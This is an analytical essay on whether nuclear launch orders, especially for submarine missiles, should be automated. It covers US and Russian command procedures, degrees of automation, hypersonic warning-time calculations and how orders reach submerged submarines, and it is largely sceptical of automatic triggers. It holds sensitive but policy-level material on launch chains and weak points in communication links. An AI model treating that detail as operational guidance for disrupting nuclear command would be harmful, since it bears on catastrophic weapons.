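# Automating the Launch of Submarine Nuclear Weapons: Hypersonic Warning Times, Russian and American Moves, and Human Control

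## How nuclear launch orders are given, and what automating them would mean

Automated launch means that a machine following preset rules issues the order to fire nuclear weapons without a new human decision. The idea goes back to the Cold War, when Soviet planners feared that an American attack would kill their leaders before anyone could retaliate. Hypersonic missiles, which fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course in flight, have revived it. Some strategists and commentators argue that these weapons leave a president too little time to recognise an attack, choose a response and send an order, so an algorithm should start the retaliation. Some extend the argument to missiles on submarines.

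In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) make the argument from time most plainly. They hold that newer enemy weapons severely compress the time for all three steps of a nuclear response (detect, decide, direct). Their article treats the American command system as a whole and does not discuss submarines, an important omission because submarines are the part of the force with the least need to respond quickly.

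Russia inherited a semi-automatic retaliation system from the Soviet Union. The American designs in public debate are private proposals, and no published document shows that either country has adopted algorithmic launch for its submarine missiles.

### The forces and the second strike

Both countries keep nuclear weapons on land, in the air and at sea. American land-based missiles sit in fixed underground silos that an enemy can target in advance. Their crews can fire them within minutes, and nobody can recall them after launch. Bombers are slow, but commanders can send them into the air early in a crisis and recall them later. Ballistic missile submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles and hide at sea. They are the hardest of the three to destroy and the hardest to reach with a message.

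Deterrence depends on the enemy believing that an attack would bring unbearable retaliation. A country therefore needs a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive the enemy's first strike and retaliate. Petr Topychkanov, writing in Boulanin's edited volume *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), explains how the Soviet Union came to adopt this principle. A 1972 treaty barred each superpower from defending more than a small part of its territory against ballistic missiles. With the rest of its territory open to attack, the Soviet Union could deter an American first strike only by ensuring that enough of its own forces would survive one. In 1990 the two governments endorsed the same principle in a joint statement on strategic stability.

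A decapitation attack is meant to kill the leaders who can order retaliation, or to cut their links to the forces, so that nobody can order the surviving missiles to launch. It calls for a different remedy than the loss of the missiles themselves. A government that fears losing its silo-based missiles will want to launch them early, while one that fears losing its leaders will want some way for the order to go out after they are dead. People who argue for automation often conflate the two dangers.

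Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. American documents usually call this "launch under attack", though some authors keep that phrase for a launch after the first explosions. The alternative, riding out the attack, means waiting until it has landed before deciding how to respond. The United States government does not publish which of these its plans favour. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, describes this silence as a deliberate way to keep an enemy from planning around the American response.

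### From the satellite to the firing crew

Launch orders are given through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, people, procedures and radio links that a country uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and get orders to its forces. NC3 is a large collection of systems, of which the US Air Force alone owns more than 100, according to Shanahan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never fire otherwise, and these two requirements conflict throughout NC3.

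An American launch order in response to an attack would begin with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust almost as soon as the rocket leaves the ground. Ground stations pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado Springs, to US Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs the next steps from documents and interviews with former officials. Warning teams give their commanders a first estimate of how confident they are that the attack is real. Radars at five sites then search for the missiles themselves, and can detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch. Under American practice, two physically different kinds of sensor should confirm an attack, a rule specialists call dual phenomenology.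 But a president under pressure could decide before the radars have detected anything.

Meanwhile, officers open a conference call. Advisers try to confirm what the sensors show, progressively more senior people join, and at some point the White House Military Office connects the president. In a massive surprise attack, the president would join immediately. When they begin discussing nuclear options, the Pentagon command centre convenes a more formal nuclear decision conference to settle, authenticate and send the order.

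A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries the "football", a briefcase with a book of prepared strike plans and the equipment to communicate a choice. The president may pick a plan, ask Strategic Command to draw up another if time allows, or wait. To give an order, the president proves his identity with a code on a card known as the "biscuit". The card cannot launch anything, though popular accounts say it holds "the nuclear codes". The command centre then turns the decision into an emergency action message, an encrypted order of about 150 characters that contains the strike plan, the time of launch and the codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle estimates that the centre could send it within a minute of hearing the president's decision.

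The crews check the message against sealed codes in their own safes. Five two-officer crews oversee each squadron of fifty silo missiles, and the squadron will launch if any two crews turn their keys. The missiles can launch two minutes after the order. A submarine's missiles are ready about fifteen minutes after the order arrives. The submarine stays submerged and receives the order by very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater and which aircraft can transmit from long trailing wires. The captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the firing key, and four people reportedly have to take part in the launch.

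The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, puts the flight time of a missile from Russian territory at around 30 minutes and that of a missile from a submarine near the American coast at perhaps half as long. Some analysts think that, after the mechanical and administrative steps, the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the facts and choose. An automatic trigger would save those minutes, but it would not shorten the submarine crew's quarter of an hour or help a radio signal get through.

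The ten-minute figure also depends on the United States wanting to fire before the enemy's warheads arrive. The Congressional Research Service points out that bombers already in the air and missiles at sea may survive an attack on American territory, which would let the president delay.

### Who may give the order

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The policy dates from 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in its 2024 report to Congress on nuclear strategy. The president may ask for advice but does not need anyone's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, although the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal. Hays writes at one point that the Secretary of Defense shares the authority,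 but this contradicts both the 2024 report and his own description of the president as the sole authority.

*The President and Nuclear Weapons*, a report from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), traces this arrangement to the Cold War fear of sudden annihilation, which led officials to favour speed and a single decision-maker. Relying on one person also makes the system more vulnerable to a decapitation attack, because an enemy has fewer people to kill or cut off.

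Less is publicly known about Russia's arrangements. According to Topychkanov, the president is supreme commander, and the General Staff of the armed forces asks the president whether to launch and passes on the answer. Russia also has a nuclear briefcase, the Cheget, which is part of the command system of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that operates the land-based missiles.

### Five degrees of automation

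Computers have had a part in this work since the 1950s, so asking which step a machine takes over is more useful than asking whether machines should be involved. Five degrees of automation cover the range from existing practice to a fully automatic trigger.

The mildest form of automation is machine-aided warning, in which software sorts the sensor data and people judge what the result means. Hays recounts that by the 1970s American warning satellites used automated recognition of infrared signatures to separate missile plumes from background clutter. Nobody could do this by eye fast enough.

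With machine-suggested options, software also proposes a response. Lowther and McGiffin call their version of this "manual mode". In peacetime, the president would review a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a preferred response to each. In a real attack, the system would display the stored choice that best fits the situation, and the president could reject it. This is a proposal, and nobody has announced that they are building it.

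Predelegation gives lower-ranking officers authority in advance to launch under stated conditions. It belongs on the scale because the president again decides before the event by setting a rule, although here a human applies it. The nearest public American example is the airborne command post, an aircraft from which a senior officer can direct nuclear operations if the centres on the ground stop working. The procedures for handing over authority are classified. The aircraft's launch control system has a limited role, sending the firing command to the silos once the officers on board have decided to launch.

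A dead hand is a system meant to ensure retaliation after a country's leaders have been killed or cut off. In one version, the machine establishes that the conditions for retaliation hold, and a person then launches. The Soviet system has this form in one chapter of Boulanin's volume, which calls it Dead Hand and uses the name Perimeter only for the rockets that would radio the launch orders to the forces. Sensors look for the shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If they detect these and the links to the leadership are dead, the system transfers launch authority to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. In another chapter, Topychkanov calls the whole command system Perimeter and describes it as able to run without a human decision, so the two accounts differ on how automated the Soviet design was.

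The most automated of the five is the fully automatic trigger, the only one that amounts to automated launch. In the "automatic mode" that Lowther and McGiffin propose, the system would detect incoming weapons, match the attack to the closest response on the president's list and authorise that response itself. The president would have no further part after filling in the list and switching the system on.

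A "human in the loop" rule excludes this last degree of automation by requiring a person's active decision before any weapon is launched. Silence, or a failure to press a cancel button, does not count. The rule does not specify who the person is, how much they know or how many seconds they have, so a president with a full briefing and a lieutenant colonel with a checklist would both satisfy it.

### Fixed rules and machine learning

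"Automation" can mean two different kinds of software. In a rule-based system, programmers write down every condition and its result. For example, if the sensors detect explosions and the line to the capital is dead, the system moves to the next step. Anyone who can read the code can work out in advance what the system will do. The Soviet design was rule-based, and the chapter on it in Boulanin's volume compares it to an automated telephone exchange.

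In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples instead of written conditions, and the program adjusts itself until it finds statistical patterns that separate one kind from another. This works well when people cannot put the difference into words, as with telling a missile plume from sunlit cloud. But while engineers can see the program's inputs and outputs, they have trouble following the steps between, so they cannot be sure how it will respond to something unlike its examples. No large nuclear attack has ever taken place, so a real one would be unlike any of them.

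Automating a launch does not require machine learning. Boulanin observed in 2019 that fairly traditional rule-based software would be enough to automate command and control further, and that the nuclear-armed states seemed to agree that they should not do so. A government that wanted an automatic trigger could have had one in the 1980s, so recent progress in AI matters less than one might expect. Machine learning might, however, change the quality of the warning that sets off the trigger.

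Lowther and McGiffin would use both kinds. Learning algorithms would handle narrow tasks such as reading infrared data, while the responses would come from the president's list. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree before an assessment moved forward, and a disagreement would bring in a human. This precaution is sensible, but it returns the doubtful cases to people who, according to the argument about warning time, cannot act fast enough. The system would also have to match a real attack to a scenario from a peacetime meeting. The two will seldom be identical, so somebody has to define in advance what counts as a close match, and that definition would determine which weapons are launched.

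### What the argument needs

The case for letting an algorithm launch submarine missiles is a chain of claims. All of them have to hold.

1. Hypersonic missiles shorten the warning by enough to turn a decision that a president could make into one that nobody could.
2. The retaliation must begin within that shorter time. This is at least arguable for missiles in silos. For a submarine that the enemy cannot find, someone has to show what would be lost by waiting.
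3. The human decision is the step most likely to fail, more so than the sensors, the radio link to the submarine or the crew.
4. A computer would repair that failure better than the less drastic remedies, among them predelegation, airborne command posts and plans for riding out an attack.
5. The sensors and software can tell a real attack from a false alarm with almost no errors, in the middle of a crisis and against an enemy who may be trying to deceive them.
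6. The enemy knows that the trigger exists, believes that it works and becomes more cautious as a result, by enough to outweigh the added risk of a war that starts by mistake.

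## How much warning time hypersonic missiles take away

The case for an automatic trigger starts from time compression, meaning that leaders have less time between detecting an attack and the last moment they can order a response. Hypersonic missiles shorten that time for some targets, but how much depends less on their top speed than on where the enemy fires them from, how high they fly and which sensors have to detect them.

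The word "hypersonic" covers two kinds of weapon. A hypersonic glide vehicle rides a large rocket to the edge of space, falls back into the upper atmosphere and glides to its target without power. A hypersonic cruise missile has an engine that burns fuel with oxygen from the air, so it is powered for most of its flight. It is slower than a long-range glider and has a much shorter range.

### The time budget

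Warning time can be no longer than a missile's flight time, which, as noted earlier, is about 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile from Russia and about half that for a missile from a submarine near the coast. The usual figure for a hypersonic cruise missile fired from nearby is roughly six minutes, but this depends entirely on what "nearby" means. Wright and Tracy (2024), in *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, quote the manager of an American test programme, who expected a missile of this type to hit targets 900 to 1,100 km away within 10 to 12 minutes. At that speed, a missile would cover about 550 km in six minutes.

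A president who wants to use the silo-based missiles before the enemy destroys them has to decide early enough for them to launch. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) gives five minutes as the minimum for the launch sequence. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) is a minute-by-minute account by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the silo-based Minuteman missiles. In it, about ten minutes pass between the president's decision and the departure of the last silo missile. The salvo itself takes five of those minutes because the missiles leave their silos in a programmed sequence. *Hypersonic Glide Vehicles* (Fetter, Thies and Mizin, 2024) allows nine minutes.

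| Attack | Flight time | Left if launching takes 5 minutes | Left if launching takes 9 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile | 30 min | 25 min | 21 min |
| Submarine missile on a normal path | 15 min | 10 min | 6 min |
| Hypersonic cruise missile from about 550 km | 6 min | 1 min | none |

The remaining time has to cover detection, assessment and the decision. In Blair's timeline, a satellite detects the launch within the first minute, the warning teams give their estimate by the fourth, and reaching the president and the advisers can take until the ninth. A briefing of about a minute follows, and the president then has some seven minutes to deliberate, less than a quarter of a 30-minute flight. With a submarine-launched missile, the same procedure barely fits into the flight time, because the president might not join the call until the time for deciding had run out.

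Automating the launch would gain very little in the case that seems to favor it most, the bottom row of the table, where a hypersonic cruise missile is fired from off the American coast. If a computer ordered the launch at the first satellite detection, one minute into the flight, the five-minute salvo from the silos would end just as the enemy missile landed. That missile could not reach the silos anyway, because the nearest ones, in Montana, are some 900 km from the Pacific. It could reach Washington, which is less than 200 km from the Atlantic. The missile is therefore a decapitation threat, and firing the silo missiles sooner would not protect the people in Washington.

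### Launch under attack since 1979

American officials were already planning around similarly short warning times in the early 1960s. In 1961 the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told a senator that fifteen minutes of radar warning was enough to assess an attack, convene the president and other leaders, send the order and launch all the alert bombers and many of the missiles, according to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental research group. McNamara did not want to use this ability. When an Air Force general cited it as a reason to buy warning satellites, McNamara, by one witness's account, answered furiously that the United States would never launch on warning while he was secretary and Kennedy was president.

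By the late 1970s satellites could give nearly 30 minutes of warning, and the Pentagon worried that Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy American missile silos. On 1 October 1979 planners added a launch-under-attack option to the war plan. At first it covered only Minuteman missiles, but during the 1980s planners extended it to bombers and submarine missiles. Harold Brown, then Secretary of Defense, supported the option as a deterrent because a Soviet planner could no longer count on catching the missiles in their silos.

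Others in the government disliked it from the start. A 1978 Pentagon study concluded that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". William Odom, on the White House national security staff, objected in 1979 that the warning system was not good enough to establish that the silos were under attack. He added that the option aimed many of its warheads at Soviet silos that would by then be empty. Under President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but Soviet planners were to remain unsure of that. George W. Bush as a candidate and Barack Obama as president criticised the quick-reaction posture, but both left it in place.

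Submarine missiles do not fit the option well because they launch too late. In Blair's timeline, they start to leave the water 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, several minutes after the first Russian warheads explode.

A mid-1981 Pentagon report, also in the archive's records, gives a shorter deadline than any that hypersonic missiles have produced. In the Soviet submarine attack it examined, the first strikes on American command links came 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedure could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time. The Reagan administration responded by trying to improve the command system. The 3.5-minute figure is hard to reconcile with American intelligence estimates of the time, which gave the newer Soviet submarine missiles a minimum flight time of about 13 minutes, unless the planners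 had older, shorter-range missiles in mind. Still, it shows that the Pentagon was planning around a deadline of under six minutes more than forty years ago.

### Why speed misleads

Long-range ballistic missiles reach up to Mach 20, or twenty times the speed of sound, and did so decades before anyone fielded a glider. A long-range glider launches on the same kind of rocket, so it starts at about the same speed. An ordinary ballistic missile then climbs more than 1,000 km, which makes its path long, but it spends most of the flight in space, where there is no air to slow it. The glider takes a flatter, shorter route and meets air resistance for most of it.

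In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2021) calculated how air resistance affects a hypersonic glider. They based their simulated glider on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle, and launched it on the same type of rocket as a ballistic warhead of equal weight. In the simulation, the glider begins to glide about ten minutes after launch, 3,100 km away, at a height of 49 km and a speed of 6.1 km per second.

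From there the glider slows at a rate of roughly (g − v²/r) ÷ (L/D), where g is the pull of gravity, v the speed, r the distance from the centre of the Earth, and L/D the ratio of lift to drag, which Tracy and Wright set at 2.6. At 6 km per second, the curve of the path around the Earth offsets a little over half of the glider's weight, and lift has to carry the rest. The resulting drag slows the glider by about 1.6 metres per second every second. As it slows, lift must carry more of the weight, so drag increases and the glider sinks into denser air. A glider that starts at 6 km per second has lost half its speed after 6,000 km.

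Fetter and colleagues take their flight times from this model. Over 6,000 km, the glider takes 19 minutes and a ballistic missile on its usual high arc takes 25. Over 8,500 km, the times are 28 and 31 minutes. So the glider saves three to six minutes, and less the farther it flies. But the same ballistic missile can fly a depressed trajectory, a low, flat arc that avoids both the long climb and most of the air. On that path it arrives two to four minutes before the glider.

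This qualifies a well-known reply to the time-compression argument. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) had named hypersonic weapons among the technologies that leave leaders less time. In reply, the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien argued in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that Avangard, Russia's intercontinental glider, is slower than a traditional missile on a long path and so gives leaders more time. In the model, this is true when the glider is compared with a ballistic missile on a low arc. On a direct route of 8,500 km, however, the glider arrives three minutes before a missile on the usual high arc. If its lead kept shrinking at the same rate on longer routes, it would disappear at about 11,000 km, and a glider that swerved around defences would lose it sooner. O'Brien overstated his case, but a gain of three minutes in 31 is too small to support the claim of a revolution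 that he was arguing against.

Moving the launch point shortens warning time much more. General John Hyten told the Senate in 2019 that a ballistic missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and that a hypersonic weapon might take half that or even less, depending on where the enemy launched it. A ballistic missile fired from a submarine close to the coast also takes half the time.

One weakness of the simulation is that it models the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011. Breaking Defense (2021) questioned whether that vehicle is a good guide to newer weapons, and noted that the study itself accepts that better designs would change the numbers significantly. But even a glider with no drag, starting its glide at the same point and speed, would need about 25 minutes to cover 8,500 km, roughly the same time as a ballistic missile on the low path.

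### Low, fast missiles from submarines

Low arcs matter most for submarine-launched missiles, because their flights are already short. In *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, Gronlund and Wright (1992) concluded from their calculations that existing American and former Soviet submarine missiles flown on low arcs could attack bomber bases up to about 2,000 km away, and possibly 3,000 km.

Gronlund and Wright's detailed example is the American Trident II, which covers 1,850 km in 12.5 minutes on its most efficient path. They found that it covers the same distance in about seven minutes if it turns sharply towards the target early in the flight and peaks at between 60 and 120 km. On this lower path, a 3,000 km flight takes nine to ten minutes. The warhead comes in at a shallow angle, which keeps it in the atmosphere longer, heats it more and makes it less accurate. It would still be accurate enough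 to wreck parked bombers, which a blast can destroy from several kilometres away. Against hardened targets such as silos, the missile would need a new type of warhead that can steer as it descends.

They also reported an estimate that the United States would need about ten minutes from the launch of such a missile to launch its own silo-based missiles. The estimate includes no time for a decision and probably none for radar confirmation, so it roughly describes what an automatic trigger would achieve. Even so, it is three minutes longer than the Trident's seven-minute flight.

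It is less clear whether Russia could carry out such an attack. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) reported no sign that the Soviet Union could fly its submarine missiles this way or was trying to. Their guidance computers steered every flight by a fixed programme. The longer-range missiles needed time above the atmosphere to sight on a star and correct their course, and their warheads could probably not have withstood the heat of a shallow descent. A submarine with twelve missiles also took four or five minutes to fire them all, so the attack would have lost much of its surprise. The CIA expected to notice any test flights. Its judgement applied to the weapons of 1982. Gronlund and Wright were more concerned with what physics would allow, and they proposed a ban on low-arc test flights because no military would rely on a manoeuvre it had never tried.

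### What radar can see

A hypersonic glider reduces warning time more by staying out of radar view than by arriving sooner. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides low, distant objects. The line from the radar to an object on its horizon meets the Earth's radius at a right angle, so the Pythagorean theorem gives the distance as √(2Rh + h²), where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and h is the object's height. A glider at a height of 40 km comes into view about 715 km away, while a ballistic warhead at 1,200 km comes into view about 4,090 km away. At 6 km per second, the glider reaches the radar two minutes after it comes into view. The warhead, at 7 km per second, takes almost ten minutes.

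Those numbers are for a radar beside the target. The United States has radars much farther forward, including one at Thule in Greenland. Fetter and colleagues analyzed a case well suited to the Thule radar, in which Russia fires from its missile base at Dombarovsky at the American silos around Minot, North Dakota, on a course that passes almost directly over Thule.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | Ballistic warhead | Glider |
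|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Radar at Thule detects the weapon | 9 | 18 |
| Last moment for an order to launch | 23 | 20 |
| Impact at Minot | 32 | 29 |
| Time to decide after radar detection | 14 | 2 |

The glider gives the president twelve minutes less warning than the ballistic warhead, nine because radar detects it later and three because it arrives sooner. On other routes, radar would detect the glider even later. The twelve-minute loss is the best evidence for the time-compression argument, but it depends on the president waiting for radar confirmation. From the first satellite detection, the president would have 22 minutes against the ballistic warhead and 19 against the glider.

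Russia would also need hundreds of gliders to threaten most of the 400 American silos. If it built that many, Fetter and colleagues suggest, Washington might drop the radar requirement and accept two infrared detections from different satellite systems, one of the rocket and one of the glider. This would be faster, but the two checks would be somewhat less independent because both would rely on heat.

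### What satellites can see

Hypersonic gliders take away very little of the warning that infrared satellites provide. The satellites detect the rocket at launch, whatever it carries. They can then track the glider itself, because friction heats its surface to well over 1,000 degrees Celsius, whereas a ballistic missile coasting through space is typically below about 27 degrees.

Tracy and Wright compared the heat of their simulated glider with the sensitivity of American sensors. If the glider started at 6 km per second, the older satellites, from the Defense Support Program of the 1970s, could follow it for the first 19 minutes of its glide, in which it would cover about three quarters of its maximum range. The newer Space-Based Infrared System, whose first satellite went up in 2011, should be able to follow it almost to the end. That system's sensitivity is secret, so they based the second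 result on a published estimate for a similar sensor built from commercial parts.

The United States has since been adding satellites, including the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor, that are designed to track gliders as well as spot launches. Russia has also used warning satellites since the 1970s, but its coverage is thinner. Its last Soviet-era satellites stopped working in 2014, and it began launching replacements in 2015. Russia does not publish how many of these work in 2026 or which parts of the oceans they cover.

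Russia is therefore more exposed to the radar problem than the United States. If its satellites missed a launch at sea, its first warning would come when the missile rose above a radar's horizon, which for a low-flying weapon could be two minutes before impact. Fetter and colleagues note that nobody outside Russia knows whether the country requires radar confirmation before launching on warning.

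### Losing time and losing certainty

A glider also makes it hard to tell where an attack is going, because it can keep turning. A ballistic missile's path is fixed once its engines stop, so a computer can predict the point of impact. O'Brien points out that the president would still know roughly how many weapons were on the way and could judge the scale of the attack from that.

The area a glider could strike shrinks as the flight goes on. By the time the simulated glider has cooled too much for the newer satellites to detect, it has slowed to 1.6 km per second. It can then travel at most another 400 km forward or 200 km to the side, so its possible targets lie within an area about the size of Pennsylvania. Ground radars near the target should pick it up again for the last few hundred kilometres.

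Before that point, a government may assume the worst. Fetter and colleagues describe a country that sees a single glider approaching and fears for its missile launchers, command posts or warning radars. It might fire first to avoid losing them, even though the glider was aimed at an airfield. The missiles are also expensive, which adds to the danger because an observer may reason that nobody would use one on a minor target. Many of them can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so the payload is uncertain too.

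This may be why experts who are unimpressed by gliders still worry about them. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear policy specialist at the Middlebury Institute, told Scientific American in *Russia's New Nuclear Missiles Squeeze Response Time* (2019) that gliders descend more slowly than existing warheads. He also warned that Russia's new weapons, taken together, "add complexity and reduce decision time".

An automatic trigger addresses only the second half of that complaint. A computer can react faster than a president, but it has the same sensor data. Because a glider's target becomes clearer only as time passes, an earlier launch would be based on less information about what the enemy is attacking.

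### Who loses time

Against a glider on a direct route, the crews and commanders of the American silos lose only three to six minutes of warning, or about twelve if they require radar confirmation. Russia began deploying its Avangard glider in 2019 on ageing SS-19 missiles, and also plans to put it on the new Sarmat missile. Avangard's main purpose is probably to get past American missile defences, whose long-range interceptors cannot engage anything below an altitude of about 100 km.

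Leaders in Washington have more to fear from Zircon, a hypersonic cruise missile that Russia can fire from surface ships, submarines and land. Wright and Tracy give it a reported range of about 400 km at Mach 5 to 6. *Not Quite a Diamond*, Luftlage's 2026 article on the missile, reports that President Putin has credited it with Mach 9, and that the chief of Russia's General Staff said it covered 450 km in 4.5 minutes in a 2020 test. That implies an average speed of about 1.7 km per second, which fits Mach 5 to 6 but not Mach 9. Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that Russia's stock grew from about 40 missiles in April 2024 to as many as 230 in April 2026. Russia has been using them in Ukraine with conventional warheads.

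To hit Washington with a Zircon, a submarine would have to come within roughly 200 km of the American coast. The missile would then fly the 400 km to the city in about four minutes, while an ordinary subsonic cruise missile would take almost half an hour. In theory, that cuts warning time by more than twenty minutes, the largest loss the United States faces from any hypersonic weapon.

Warning time depends on when a missile is detected as well as how long it flies. Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles from Russian submarines off the coast to reach their targets undetected, so their half hour of flight would give no warning. Zircon is easier to detect. Its type of engine works only at high speed, so a rocket has to accelerate the missile first, and satellites have a fair chance of seeing the rocket's flame. They may lose the missile afterwards, since it cruises at about the speed at which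 the simulated glider became too cool to see. A few minutes of uncertain warning would still be more than a slow, stealthy missile gives. Washington has faced that older threat since the Cold War, as O'Brien observes, and has prepared for it by dispersing leaders among several fixed and mobile command posts.

European governments lose the most warning time. They are close enough to Russian bases for medium-range missiles to reach them, and they have little time to spare. According to an article from the JAPCC (2024), a NATO-affiliated centre for the study of air power, national leaders might have only a few minutes between the detection of a first strike and its arrival. Russia's Kinzhal missile, which is launched from fighter aircraft, has a range of up to 2,000 km. At Mach 10 it would cover that distance in about 11 minutes, compared with roughly two hours for a subsonic cruise missile.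 Intermediate-range ballistic missiles have posed a similar threat for decades. The National Strategic Research Institute, an American university centre for defence research, estimates that the type Russia fired at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024 would take a couple of tens of minutes to reach targets elsewhere in Europe.

Russia faces the same problem from the sea. The American army and navy have developed a common glide vehicle for trucks, surface ships and submarines. It carries only conventional warheads, but a Russian officer tracking one on a screen could not verify that. The United States once planned to put conventional warheads on Trident missiles but dropped the plan because Russia might have mistaken one for a nuclear attack. In May 2024 Fetter and colleagues counted no hypersonic weapons in the operational American arsenal, and the navy planned to deploy its version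 in 2025, but nuclear-armed Tridents were already at sea. If one flew the low path that Gronlund and Wright calculated, a target 1,850 km away would have seven minutes of warning, or less if the satellites missed the launch.

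## Why submarines can wait, and why their orders may not reach them

A submarine hidden at sea does not have to fire before the enemy's warheads land. A president who waits may lose the missiles in silos, but the attacker does not know where the submarines are, so their missiles will work as well an hour after the attack as a minute before it. In Blair's timeline, they leave the water after the first Russian explosions anyway. A planner might still want to fire them quickly, for example to hit Russian missiles that have not yet launched. But retaliation does not depend on firing quickly, so a short warning time gives no direct reason to automate a submarine's launch.

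*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) compares how the United States, Russia and China protect their missile submarines. American submarines patrol alone across tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, an area so large that they are hard to find. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and leave from ports close to American allies, so both navies keep them near home, in waters they can defend with aircraft, ships, mines and attack submarines. Naval specialists call these waters bastions, and Russia's are probably in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk. Stefanick expects all three countries to keep a reliable second strike at sea for at least 20 years.

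A submarine in port has no such protection, because satellites can see it and missiles can hit it. The US Navy also worries about cheaper weapons, including drones and anti-tank rockets (Peck 2026, *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones*). A surprise attack would probably destroy the submarines in harbour, but the United States has 14 missile submarines and usually keeps eight or more at sea.

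The stronger case for automation starts with the risk of decapitation, an attack on a country's leadership and command system. Such an attack could leave submarine crews with working missiles and no orders, even if it missed every submarine.

### How an order reaches a submerged crew

Seawater absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity, and it absorbs higher frequencies faster. A signal weakens by a factor of about 2.7 over each "skin depth". This distance is 1/√(πfμσ), where f is the frequency, μ the magnetic permeability of the water and σ its conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre. The skin depth is under two centimetres at 300 megahertz, a frequency typical of military aircraft and satellite radio, and 1.8 metres at 20 kilohertz, in the very-low-frequency band.

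According to SlashGear's *Here's What Makes The US Navy's New Doomsday Plane So Special*, very-low-frequency signals reach about 60 feet (18 metres) underwater. At that depth, a 20-kilohertz signal is about 1/30,000 as strong as it was just below the surface, but a sensitive receiver can still pick it up. A submarine can stay deeper by trailing a long wire antenna that floats up towards the surface. Extremely low frequencies reach much deeper, and Hays also lists them among the ways to contact submarines, but the US Navy closed its transmitters for that band in 2004.

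A 20-kilohertz wave is 15 km long, so the transmitter needs an enormous antenna. Shore stations hang theirs from masts hundreds of metres tall. The navy's relay aircraft, the E-6B Mercury, trails a wire several kilometres long and flies in a tight, steeply banked circle so that the wire hangs as near to vertical as possible. The channel carries very little data. At 50 bits per second, a common rate for such naval transmissions, an emergency action message of 150 characters takes at least 15 seconds.

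The command centre sends the message by several routes at once, including satellites, shore stations and relay aircraft. Each aircraft's crew check the message before they send it on. NAVAIR, which buys the navy's aircraft, says the relay wing's mission is to "receive, verify and retransmit" these messages. On the submarine, two people independently compare the message with the sealed codes, and no single person has all the information needed to arm and fire. The submarine's crew do not acknowledge the order, because a reply could give away their position, so the sender cannot be sure that the message arrived.

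The checks on board show whether a message carries valid codes, but not who or what decided to send it. If a government gave those codes to a computer, the submarine's crew would receive what looked like an ordinary order from the president and would carry it out. A government could therefore automate launch from a crewed submarine by putting a machine in the president's place, and the people further down the chain would not know.

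The launch control system that the US Navy describes on the E-6B can fire land-based missiles remotely, but nobody can fire a submarine's missiles this way.

### Where an attack could break the chain

The most exposed links are on land. Hays points out that many important command sites cluster around Washington, Colorado Springs and a few other places. The shore transmitters are also few, fixed and impossible to hide. An enemy could jam, hack or destroy communications satellites, and a submarine can use them only with an antenna at the surface. Nuclear explosions can disrupt radio signals travelling through the atmosphere and produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages unprotected electronics.

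Relay aircraft are harder to destroy once they are in the air, but they need runways, tanker aircraft and safe airspace. The navy has 16 E-6Bs and plans to replace them with 31 E-130Js, according to an April 2026 Pentagon report cited in TWZ's *Navy ‘Doomsday Plane’ Fleet To Almost Double In Size With New E-130Js*. The larger fleet should make it easier to keep some aircraft airborne or dispersed. However, MiGFlug's *The Navy’s New Doomsday Plane Is Late* cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the decision to start production had slipped by about a year.

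An automatic trigger would make up for only some of this damage. If the enemy has destroyed the transmitters, a computer can't get an order to the submarine any better than a president can. If the transmitters work and the president is dead, a computer could issue the order, but so could a surviving successor or an officer with delegated authority. The trigger helps only when a working radio link remains and no authorised person is left to use it. A government can make that situation less likely by adding transmitters or authorising more people to give the order.

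### What governments have done instead

Governments have dealt with the same danger for decades, mostly without removing the human decision.

| Arrangement | What a person still decides | What automation would add |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne command post (in service) | A senior officer decides on the response if the ground centres are gone | A trigger would replace the officer |
| Relay aircraft (in service) | The crew check an order that someone else has given | An automatic relay would forward orders without a crew |
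| Emergency communications rockets (American, retired) | A commander gives the order and a crew launch the rocket | A trigger would do both |
| Predelegation (current American status secret) | An officer judges whether the president's conditions hold and whether to fire | Software would judge the conditions and fire |
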